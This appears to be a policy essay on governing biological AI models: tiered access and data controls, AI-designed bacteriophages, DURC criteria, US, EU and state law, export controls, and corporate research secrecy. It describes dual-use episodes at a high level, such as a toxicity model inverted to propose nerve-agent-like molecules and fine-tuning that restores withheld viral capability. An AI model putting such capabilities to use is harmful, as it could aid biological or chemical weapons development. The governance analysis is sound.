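| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model trained on many kinds of protein or genome sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity, but probably wouldn't work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
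| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on what different variants do | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

To confirm that someone is an identifiable, legitimate user, the host would check an email address or telephone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. When users also need a reason for access, the host would verify their identity more carefully, for instance with a video call or a government ID, and look for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications. When access is for a specific project, the host would ask for grant documents or evidence of institutional oversight, or contact a colleague who knows about the plans.

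Even the strictest of these checks are lighter than the ones DNA suppliers run when an order resembles a pathogen or toxin. Carter and Butchello accept this because a model produces only information. A model connected to laboratory robots might need more oversight.

A model moves up the scale if it could help someone design a more harmful virus or toxin, particularly if it was developed with new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything known, or works across many organisms. The invented antibody-escape model would probably be at level 4 if the group had made its own measurements on a high-risk virus. A vaccine designer could then use the group's website after giving a reason and passing the identity checks, but would need a documented project to receive the weights.

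Another developer might put the same model at level 3. Judging the level well requires knowing how people develop biological weapons and where they get stuck, and most modelers don't know this. As a substitute for a full assessment, Carter and Butchello therefore list possible misuses for eight kinds of tool, adapted from work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. They developed the framework through interviews and a workshop, so it reflects expert opinion. Nobody has tested whether models at the higher levels help attackers more.

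People at famous universities can pass the checks most easily. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed warned that common signs of legitimacy disadvantage researchers at newer or poorer institutions, especially in the Global South. A good scientist may have no institutional email address and few publications. The proposed remedies are to accept other reasonable evidence, have a person decide instead of relying on automated checks, and keep access free or cheap for everyone who qualifies.

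Carter and Butchello also argue that hosted access can be fairer than open weights. A laboratory without powerful computers or a programmer gains little from being able to download a large model, but could use a simple website. This argument is convincing for routine use. Hosted access is less helpful to researchers who want to change the model in ways the host doesn't support, have an unreliable internet connection, or live in a country the host blocks.

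Researchers also have to trust whoever runs the service. A platform run by the US government could deter users from other countries. One interviewee said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. To provide security, identity checks must record who studies what, and a future government or a thief could misuse that record.

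Restricting access costs money, because a host needs computers, software maintenance, legal advice and staff to review applications. Interviewees at US national laboratories were confident that they could manage, but academic groups often have no money for it and lose the people who know how the system works. NTI's case studies include a small, unnamed international organization in a situation much like that of IBBIS. The organization expected to spend staff time on every applicant and perhaps pay lawyers to handle user agreements and export controls. Microsoft could endow IBBIS, but few authors have a sponsor able to fund a host in this way.

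Carter and Butchello want research funders to pay for shared platforms so that each group does not have to build its own. A shared platform would also apply the same rules to similar models. However, it could attract thieves, since one break-in might expose many models.

Authors who restrict material may also have trouble publishing. Most journals and many funders require open data and tools. Several developers told Carter and Butchello that they had negotiated with publishers over what to release. One participant suggested that journals create managed-access platforms for the work they publish. That would help authors who can't afford their own, but journals would then have to decide who gets access.

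The proposal deals with leaks mainly through licenses. Users could share a level 2 model only with other legitimate users, and could not share models at levels 3 and 4. For the riskier models, the host could require a signature on the license instead of a click, or let users work with the weights on protected machines that block downloads.

None of this can restrict models that are already public. Evo 2 had much in common with the level 2 example when it was released, and its weights have been publicly available since. The framework could still guide the release of its successors.

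### Five levels for new pathogen data

More than 100 researchers at a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering endorsed controls on data to keep people from using AI for harmful purposes such as bioweapons. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). These don't correspond to the biosafety levels that laboratories use, despite the similar name.

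| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | None, apart from optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, activity logs and limits on how fast users can retrieve data |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals jump between species, survive in the environment or evade tests | Identity checks, physical security keys and hidden markers for tracing leaks |
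| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known strains | Screening beforehand and the closest monitoring, inside a secure research environment |

The evidence for controlling data comes mostly from ESM3 and Evo 2, which did poorly on virus-related tasks because their developers had left viral data out. Some members of the BDL team then fine-tuned Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses. This improved its ability to predict viral sequences it had not seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

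These results support the idea that a model's abilities depend on its data, including data that someone adds back later. But they measure only prediction, which falls short of designing a more dangerous virus and making it work.

Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only newly created data. The virus genomes in public databases will stay public. But large sets of measurements of what individual mutations do are expensive and take expertise to produce, so there are fewer sources to control. The next set also isn't online yet. The levels would cover the invented group's measurements if they were new, probably at BDL-4 if the virus belonged to a family that could cause a pandemic. The restriction would achieve much less if another laboratory had already published similar measurements.

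The secure research environments at the top two levels are stricter than an IBBIS agreement, because the user never receives the data. Scientists send their code to a protected computer that holds the data, and they can take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers already study patient records this way through systems such as OpenSAFELY in England. For the most hazardous data, the rules would also stop users from exporting the weights of any model they trained, since the weights could contain much of what the model learned from the data.

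This arrangement helps with some kinds of reproducibility, because another approved researcher can run the same code on exactly the same data, and some health systems publish a log of every job. It works badly for anyone who wants to combine the data with material stored elsewhere or try something the operator has not allowed for. Existing systems have also not been shown to support large AI training runs, which might require special computing clusters.

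Those clusters would be too expensive for small laboratories to build. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform, with usage fees to help run it. The fees would need to be low, or the platform would exclude the laboratories it was supposed to help.

Restricting access can also delay research. The NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. The BDL proposal therefore includes guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right to appeal to someone neutral. Researchers would classify their data before they began collecting it, so that restrictions would not surprise them when they came to publish.

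The restrictions would no longer apply to any pathogen causing a large, ongoing outbreak, because health agencies would need to share data quickly. This exception is sensible, but once the outbreak ended, nobody could make the data private again, and it would cover exactly the viruses that had proved able to spread among people.

The largest scientific doubt is about the ranking, which puts measurements of what mutations do above plain genetic sequences on the assumption that models need those measurements to learn the most dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well viruses function from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if this approach worked widely. The studies they cite include a 2025 preprint on viruses designed by AI.

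### The AI-designed viruses

*Science* published that study, by Samuel King and colleagues, in August 2026. It produced the 16 working bacteriophages from Stanford University and the Arc Institute. According to *Scientific American*, the researchers used two models trained on the genomes of more than two million bacteriophages, with a natural phage called ΦX174 as the template. A mixture of the new phages quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural one, according to the summary reproduced in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Doctors could eventually use such mixtures against infections that resist other treatments.

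The group took its main precaution before it had anything to publish. According to Zimmer (2026), the researchers were already thinking about the dangers when they trained Evo, and left out viruses that infect people and other eukaryotes. Anyone could read about the method in the preprint, and Evo 2's weights were already open. This was nearly the opposite of the Paraphrase arrangement, in which the researchers worked with dangerous proteins and then restricted what readers could see.

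Leaving out the data let other scientists examine and reuse Evo 2 without applying to a committee, signing an agreement or belonging to a well-known university. But the fine-tuning experiment had already exposed the weakness of this approach.

Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) raised the possibility of deadly pathogens appearing too quickly for surveillance systems to stop, but the study it covered doesn't show that this is possible. The new viruses attack *E. coli*, and the researchers had a well-understood natural phage to work from. A virus that spreads among people has to enter human cells, avoid the immune system and survive transmission to the next person, and the researchers didn't ask a model to design for any of these abilities.

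Phage genomes are BDL-0, so the proposal would have left this study's training data unrestricted. If the same method worked for viruses that infect animals or people, genome sequences alone might be enough to design them, and tight control of BDL-3 and BDL-4 data would protect less than its supporters hope.

In a commentary published alongside the paper, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke concluded that AI can now compose viral genomes but that "the governance to safely steer it does not" exist. Hanke also co-wrote the BDL proposal, so he has a particular remedy in mind. Neither that remedy nor an IBBIS-style agreement could have done much at the journal stage in August 2026, because the preprint, Evo 2's weights and the genomes of many human viruses were already public.

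## Which AI research would need review, and who could require it?

A review of the AI-designed phages would have been useful only if it came long before the study reached *Science*. Biologists get an early review because a definition specifies which projects they must declare, and a funding agency can withhold money if they don't. Several researchers have proposed similar definitions for AI, but most leading AI developers don't depend on a funding agency.

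### Two ways to adapt the biological criteria

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) takes the seven kinds of experiment that the US biosecurity advisory board listed in 2007 and looks for an equivalent of each in large language models. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) uses the same seven headings but covers only biology. Under each heading it lists "capabilities of concern", things an AI model might let someone do. It gives 19 examples in total and does not claim that the list is complete.

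| Biological criterion | Grinbaum and Adomaitis: what language models might do | Pannu and colleagues: what a model might do in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Produce persuasive disinformation, deepfakes or better cyberattacks | Design how severe a disease a pathogen causes |
| Disrupts immunity or a vaccine | Outpace defenses such as watermarks and fact-checking | Design virus variants that evade existing immunity |
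| Resists treatment or evades detection | Behave in ways that people can't predict or detect | Design resistance to drugs, or sequences that DNA screening misses |
| Survives or spreads better | Disguise malicious code or text, and write it faster than people can check it | Design or predict how a pathogen spreads |
| Infects new hosts | Become cheap enough for many more people to misuse | Design changes that let an animal pathogen infect people |
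| Makes a population more susceptible | Make people dependent on AI and less able to trust what they read | Design agents that affect particular groups of people |
| Creates a new or extinct agent | Develop unexpected abilities that cause new kinds of harm | Give step-by-step help with making a pathogen |

Grinbaum and Adomaitis concluded that research on language models and other generative AI can count as DURC, but they did not want to prohibit it. They wanted independent testers to look for harms, developers to publish the test results alongside the model, and rules to divide responsibility among everyone from the programmers to the final user. They also thought the DURC label would have symbolic value by showing that politicians took the technology seriously.

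The rewritten criteria are much too broad for choosing which projects to review. The biological versions describe what an experiment does to a pathogen, so a committee can apply them to individual proposals, whereas the rewritten versions mostly describe what language models do to society. Almost any paper that makes a model cheaper or more capable contributes a little to one of these effects, and the criteria set no threshold. Grinbaum and Adomaitis themselves thought that the advisory board's original guidelines had little lasting effect on science, partly because biologists could not work with phrases such as "highly unlikely but still credible". AI researchers would find the rewritten criteria even harder to apply.

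Pannu and colleagues' list is easier to use because each entry is something a tester could try to measure. They based it on capabilities because lists of named pathogens miss anything new, and modern biotechnology often combines parts of different organisms. They recommend that reviewers look first for abilities that could help cause a pandemic, because a toxin can hurt many people but doesn't spread from person to person.

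In the published version, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues reported that researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of the listed capabilities, generating virus variants that evade immunity. The invented group's model comes close to that capability, so the group would have to declare it. Most of the other listed capabilities have no agreed test or threshold for concern. Pannu and colleagues support testing with harmless stand-ins, as EvolutionaryScale did for ESM3.

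### The argument that all research is dual-use

Sam Weiss Evans argued in 2022 that lists direct attention to dangers people already know about. His essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, "When All Research Is Dual Use," begins with researchers at a US drug company who had spent years building models to predict whether molecules were toxic. They had never considered misuse until the organizers of a security conference invited them to talk about it. They then changed the models to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours they had 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX and others that the models predicted would be more potent than known chemical weapons.

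The company's researchers meant well and knew a great deal about toxins, yet they discovered the problem only because of an invitation. Evans concluded that oversight focuses mostly on work that officials already consider worrying, so new dangers are likely to appear where nobody is looking. He would treat all research as dual-use and get scientists to think about security throughout a project. He suggested training that starts in high school, grant panels that include social scientists and security experts, and small trials of different kinds of oversight, with funders sharing the results. He said he did not want more regulations and reporting.

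This is good advice about whom to train and when to ask questions. But if everything is dual-use, a committee with 500 proposals still needs a way to choose the 20 it has time to read closely.

### Five test cases

The difference between the two lists shows up when we apply them to particular projects. Evans would call all five of these dual-use.

| Project | Rewritten DURC criteria | Capabilities of concern |
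|---|---|---|
| A method that cuts the computing needed for training by 90% | Covered, because misuse gets cheaper | Not covered |
| A test of practical virology knowledge | Unclear | Unclear |
| A genome model | A poor fit | Covered if it can design or predict a listed trait |
| A study of how well AI persuades people | Covered | Not covered |
| A tool that lets models carry out cyber tasks | Covered | Not covered |

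Nobody can directly hurt anyone with a more efficient training method, so the old US definition of DURC would probably exclude it too. I think it should, even though the method could matter a great deal. AI research ordinarily aims to make models cheaper and better, so a rule that covered this paper would cover much of the field. Officials could instead lower any legal threshold based on computing power. If a model that once took 10^26 operations to train now takes 10^25, a rule that applies only above the old figure would not cover it.

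A benchmark such as the Virology Capabilities Test is harder to classify. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped write its 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while novices with access to language models scored 28%. The latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Officials need such scores to decide which models require safeguards, and the scores contain no instructions. The questions and correct answers are more sensitive because someone could use them to train a model. Both proposals call for more testing, but neither specifies when a test itself needs review. The simplest solution is to publish the scores and restrict the answers.

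Grinbaum and Adomaitis replaced the biology in the criteria with language and computer code, so their version is a poorer fit than the original for a genome model that designs viruses. Pannu and colleagues' list clearly covers a model that predicts how well a virus spreads, but it is less clear whether it covers a general model such as Evo 2. A reviewer who tested Evo 2 at release could reasonably have cleared it, because its developers had excluded some training data, which left it weak on human viruses. But such a clearance may not hold for long. Pannu and colleagues describe an earlier open genome model with a similar exclusion, which other scientists fine-tuned on the missing kind of virus within a few weeks.

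Suppose the persuasion study compares thousands of AI-written messages to find which ones change voters' minds. The rewritten DURC criteria cover it because a propagandist could use the results, but they would equally cover a health department's study of vaccination messages. Reviewers could separate the finding that AI changes some minds from the exact prompts or fine-tuned model that does it best. Virologists and computer-security experts would have little to add. Evans's wider choice of reviewers would help more, because a psychologist or an election official might know whether the effect is large enough to matter.

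The cyber tool lets a model run commands, read the results and try again. Pannu and colleagues don't cover it, but their method would work well in computer security, where a committee could list abilities such as breaking into a well-protected system without human help. But whether the tool provides such an ability depends on the model using it. It may be harmless with the model the researchers used and dangerous with one that another company releases six months later. The researchers should test the tool with the strongest model they can get, but those tests won't show what it could do with later models.

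A broad definition also sends reviewers many more harmless papers. Suppose researchers submit 10,000 AI papers in a year and 20 of them deserve a security review. A broad screen that catches 90% of those 20 but also flags 5% of the harmless papers would send reviewers 18 papers that matter and 499 that don't. A narrower screen that catches only 70% but flags 0.5% of the harmless papers would send them 14 that matter and about 50 that don't. At ten hours a paper, reviewers would spend about 5,200 hours with the broad screen and about 640 with the narrow one. The extra 4,500 hours might be worth it if one of the four additional papers that matter could help cause a pandemic, but tired reviewers who have found nothing in the last 30 papers may well miss it.

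A short list of capabilities for each field seems the best basis for required review, starting with biology and computer security because testers in those fields have the clearest idea of what to measure. Evans's approach could cover all other research. Every group would discuss a few questions, like the one the drug company's researchers needed someone to ask them, but would not have to file the answers.

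### How far federal money reaches

A definition has little effect unless someone can make researchers apply it. US life-science review is enforced mainly through government grants, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis pointed out that companies building language models don't rely heavily on government money. They also warned that developers work in many countries, so strict rules in one may not prevent misuse in another.

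Even researchers who do take federal money have considerable freedom if they work only on computers. Under the US government's July 2026 policy on high-risk life-science research, "purely computational" work is "not prohibited", even when scientists use it to design new forms of biological agents. The treatment of the invented antibody-escape project depends on the setting:

- A US university group can train the model with a federal grant.
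- It cannot use federal money for the project if the work takes place in a country of concern, or if an institution or person of concern does part of it outside the United States.
- It needs a review before it uses a federal grant to make one of the predicted viruses.
- A company that takes no federal life-science money has no duties under the policy.

The exception for "entities of concern" depends on who does the research and where, not on what the model can do. A federal agency can't fund even a harmless model if it is built with a listed foreign institute. This may protect American expertise, but the agency can still fund a much more dangerous model built entirely by Americans, who may then post the weights where the same institute can download them.

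The policy partly covers computational work. Its definition of life-science research includes bioinformatics, and institutions that receive federal life-science funding must check all their life-science research against the policy's categories. But "dangerous gain-of-function" research has to involve a biological agent, which the policy defines as an organism or other biological material, so a file of model weights does not qualify. The harms the policy covers can include "an information hazard", so officials did recognize that knowledge can be dangerous, but they mostly left out dangerous knowledge that comes from a computer alone.

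A corporation counts as a research institution under the policy, so an AI company that accepted a federal grant for biology would also have to look for dangerous gain-of-function work among its privately funded projects. A contract to supply the government with office software would not create this duty.

For AI, the policy mainly calls for monitoring. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to track developments where biology and AI meet, including purely computational research. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* calls this group an oversight body that will review how people use and develop the technology. But the policy doesn't set a deadline for the group's first meeting, require it to publish anything or let it stop a project. The science office must review the whole policy at least every four years, which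 is a long time given how quickly AI changes. The group could still be useful if it tells officials early that the computational exception has become too broad.

### Proposals to review computational and private work

Some experts want Congress to close these gaps. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* proposes extending federal dual-use oversight to computational research and the private sector. It also calls for standard tests and a process to decide which sensitive biological datasets need managed access. The center considers current risks low and wants the law to cover only abilities that could lead to a global mass-casualty event. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article in *Science*, asks national governments to set mandatory rules for advanced biological models that could substantially help someone create a pathogen capable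 of a major epidemic.

Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey take a less sweeping approach in *Nature* (2026). According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire, they propose that DURC policies reflect new risks from AI and other recent technologies while acknowledging the wider benefits of genetically modifying viruses. This would keep a system that virologists already know, but a DURC policy that still depends on grants would not by itself reach a private AI company.

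There is also disagreement about when review should happen. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* favors reviewing the risks and benefits of biological models early in development. It points out that a model able to design an antibody against flu could also help a virus attach to human cells, so a medical purpose is not enough to clear a project. A review before training can change what data the developers use, which is much harder to do afterward. But reviewers would have to judge a model that nobody has tested, and models sometimes turn out better or worse than their developers expected.

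A 2025 National Academies report recommended waiting for evidence. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) explains that the report rejected blanket restrictions based on hypothetical future risks. Under an if-then rule, officials decide in advance which finding would trigger which response. For example, they might require managed access if a model could reliably predict how mutations change the spread of a human virus. This avoids restricting models that lack the dangerous capability, but it works only if someone runs the test before the weights are public. It would make sense to combine this rule with a short review before training, in which reviewers could decide which tests the developers must run. How the developers release the model could then depend on the results.

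AI companies have also made proposals. The Congressional Research Service describes a framework that Anthropic released in June 2026, under which developers of the most advanced models would test them for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. A company's plan for its own regulation deserves some suspicion, but this one would give an agency power it now lacks. The framework would probably not cover the hypothetical group, because its model is small and specialized.

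Congress had not adopted any of these plans by mid-November 2026. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress had enacted no law giving federal agencies broad authority over AI, either generally or in biology. Members had introduced bills on biological data standards and on tools for evaluating AI. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center describes the safeguards on leading US models as mostly voluntary.

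### What AI laws reach

Europe and some American states have gone further than Congress, but their laws were written with large commercial models in mind.

| Law | Whom it mainly covers | Main duties | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with more duties if training took over 10^25 operations | Document the model, test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents | The European Commission can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
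| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers that use over 10^26 operations, with more duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report serious incidents | No approval needed |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Developers of similarly large models | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | No approval needed |

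None of these three laws requires anyone to approve a research paper before publication, but they do affect the release of models. Under California's law, giving outsiders a model to use, modify or copy counts as deployment, so a large developer that posts a model's weights must publish a report on the model. The developer doesn't have to wait for an official to accept the report. In practice, the state laws make companies publish more about their risks.

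The European Commission has stronger powers, which it has been able to use since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It could also demand that a developer withdraw a dangerous hosted model, but a recall would do much less once people had downloaded the weights. The AI Act also does not cover most research because, as Pannu and colleagues note, it excludes models used exclusively for scientific research.

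Biological models can escape these laws because they are small. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations by multiplying the two numbers together and then by six:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24.

That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about 2% of California's. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ability to generate language, images or video is also a criterion for general-purpose models, so a genome model may not count as one.

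A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training used more than 10^23 operations. Pannu and colleagues write that developers have since trained genome models above that threshold, but the new administration revoked the order in January 2025. A low threshold for biology was a good idea, though the number of operations doesn't indicate whether a model learned about human viruses or about yeast. A law could require developers to test models above the threshold and use the results to decide which ones need review.

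### Export controls and published information

Export controls apply even to companies that have never received a grant, and they cover information as well as goods, but they generally exempt published information. Researchers who restrict their results can lose that exemption, which complicated the plan to redact the H5N1 papers. The July 2026 policy leaves export controls unchanged.

For model weights, this creates a strange incentive to publish them rather than share them more carefully. The hypothetical group could generally post its weights publicly without a license, but might need one to send them to a foreign vaccine laboratory under a confidentiality agreement.

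In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed AI models but exempted models whose weights were already public. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. Officials could create a simple license exception for researchers who share restricted biological models with vetted laboratories, which would reduce the incentive to publish those models without making publication illegal.

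Some companies also did not share their biosecurity tests because they feared increasing the risk or possibly breaking export rules, according to Pannu and colleagues. Outsiders cannot easily assess the legal concern, because separate rules on classified information and on helping others build weapons can apply even to published material.

### Free speech

A law that required approval before publication would face a harder test in American courts, which are very reluctant to let the government block a publication in advance. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere. A judge may therefore sometimes grant such an order, but the information can still come out elsewhere before a higher court rules on it.

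Software is less clearly protected than an article because it also performs tasks. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

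The law on model weights is much less settled. A researcher could argue that weights are scientific results that other scientists need to study. The government could reply that people don't read billions of numbers to learn someone's opinion, and that it wants to control a machine. I find the government's argument stronger for weights than for a paper, especially if a law covers only models that have failed a specific safety test. A vague ban on "dangerous AI research" would be much easier to challenge. Rules on how a company secures its servers or checks its customers should be even easier to defend than a narrow law on weights, because they mostly regulate what the company does.

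The German and Austrian constitutions protect freedom of research, which Grinbaum and Adomaitis consider a permanent counterweight to arguments from risk. A government that wants a review requirement to last should therefore put its review criteria in writing, set a deadline and let researchers appeal.

### Security or commercial secrecy?

Companies can withhold their own research without a law requiring it, and they can cite safety as the reason. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to current and former staff, the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. The newspaper's sources said the main purpose was to keep an advantage over competitors.

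One employee said Google DeepMind had stopped a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavorably with rivals, and a second paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it gave affected companies time to fix them before publication. Outsiders can't check either account. The six-month embargo could serve both security and commercial purposes, since it is long enough to patch a flaw or build a product.

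The problem extends beyond one company and beyond technical papers. WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harms of AI, and that this had contributed to at least two employees leaving. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research. Negative findings about jobs would not help an attacker, so security would be a poor reason to withhold them.

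Secrecy also affects the evidence the public needs to judge safety claims. When Pannu and colleagues looked at 12 AI developers in March 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a detailed account of how they tested for biological risks, and six had published nothing about it. The researchers also noticed that a section on "dangerous capabilities" was missing from a later version of a preprint they cited for Google DeepMind's tests. The company might have removed the section because it contained something hazardous, or for another reason. Several developers have published much more since, but they still choose what to include.

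A company can have both a real security reason and a commercial reason to withhold the same paper, as OpenAI may have had with GPT-2, so these cases don't show that security reviews are usually a pretense. The company's behavior is evidence of its motive. A company worried about misuse should be willing to share the result with qualified defenders, including some who work for competitors, and to name the event that would let it publish. It should also publish results that embarrass it but help no attacker. A company that withholds those too, or keeps a paper secret after a rival has published the same method, is probably protecting its business.

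California's law contains a modest remedy for the same problem. A large developer may remove material from its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. AI companies could voluntarily do the same for research papers, labeling security and commercial reasons separately. An outside reviewer could then read a sample of the withheld papers and report how often the security label was justified.
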